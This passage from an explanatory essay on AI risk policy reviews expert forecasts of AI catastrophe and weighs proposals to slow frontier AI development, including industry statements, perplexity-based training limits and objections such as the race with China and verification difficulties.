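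The catastrophe figures leave out the outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If humanity permanently lost control of its future but nobody died, that would not count as a catastrophe under the panel's question, and neither would deaths spread over decades. The question covers only catastrophes that AI causes directly, so a nuclear war between states competing over AI might not count. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, five percentage points above the figure for AI alone, and some of that difference could come from such wars. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the remaining dangers as largely separate.

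A lower threshold for catastrophe gives very different numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, and $100 billion is LEAP's threshold for its lesser harm event. Many of the study's catastrophes would therefore be recoverable disruptions by LEAP's standard, and the two sets of experts may disagree much less than the headlines suggest.

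Even with AI at or above human level by 2030, the experts place half of the century's risk after 2050. They evidently do not expect the danger to end once societies have survived the first few years of disruption.

### The call to pace the frontier

If harm becomes catastrophic mainly when it happens faster than people can repair it, slowing AI down should help. Forecasters on both sides of the LEAP debate agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, was signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

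The statement says that the world may need "the option to buy time", that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. It requests American support for an international effort to develop those tools, but does not call for a slowdown now. People who disagree about whether to slow down now could therefore sign it, which helps to explain the long list of names. News reports nevertheless presented it as a demand for a slowdown. CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026), for example, described it as a call for the American government to help slow the release of the most advanced models.

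In September, Amodei went further and called for slowing progress immediately. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Present models behave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the first step, according to Huamani (2026), *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*.

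Companies would also have to agree on what to limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to pass an agreed level until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (piece of text) that came next, so a better model scores lower. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which, with natural logarithms, means giving the correct token a probability of about one half on average.

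Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the companies' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic splits words into more tokens. Suppose two models both give the correct word a probability of one quarter. A model that treats the word as one token scores log 4, or 1.39, while a model that splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half scores 0.69 per token, although it predicts the word no better. Companies could fix this by measuring the score per letter on the same text. A deeper problem is that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own curve in reply, points out that the curve does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models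 much better at AI research.

### Objections to slowing down

Whether a slowdown would favour rivals, as critics say, depends on how large it is and who joins. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. A 2% slowdown for a year would set a company back about a week. But if American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese ones continued as before, the gap would shrink by six months, which could be the whole American lead. The objection is therefore weak against safety testing but strong against a large slowdown by one country, although Chinese companies that learn from American models would probably slow somewhat too.

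Most advocates of a pause want China to join it, and so far China has refused. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". They think this response reflects current relations with the United States and could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. President Trump had also shown no interest. Without government support, even an agreement among American companies might break antitrust law, and a single company that refused to join could leave the risk almost as high as before.

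Verification is a harder problem, and Leicht and Singer call the science of it nascent. METR had staff inside Anthropic, but its estimates of the speed-up still ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on its assumptions. If an agreement had limited companies to 1.5 times the earlier pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. Limits on things inspectors can count, such as chips or the size of training runs, would be easier to enforce but would not restrict improvements in algorithms.

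A slowdown might also lead to a larger jump later. Effective compute has been growing about thirtyfold a year. If governments banned larger training runs for two years while chip production and research continued, the first run after the ban could use 900 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. If algorithms did not improve during the ban, the jump would be about 25-fold. AI would end up no more capable than it would have been without the ban, but societies would have missed the intermediate models and the warnings that came with them.

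This objection is strong against a ban that ends suddenly, but much weaker against a limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei favours and which Chan and colleagues list among the options for governments. Under such a limit, each new model would be a modest step beyond the last. The limit would have to cover internal models as well as released ones, since a company could otherwise build up a large lead in private and reveal it all at once.

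The power to slow AI could itself be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. That would create the kind of concentrated power that people who fear disempowerment want to prevent, so courts or a legislature would need to be able to overrule any body that could stop a training run.

Even a successful slowdown would be disruptive. Rodriguez and Cox describe an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about Plan A, a proposal to slow AI development through an agreement between the United States and China. Under the plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. This upheaval is the tradeoff for spreading AI's power widely and keeping the changes reversible.
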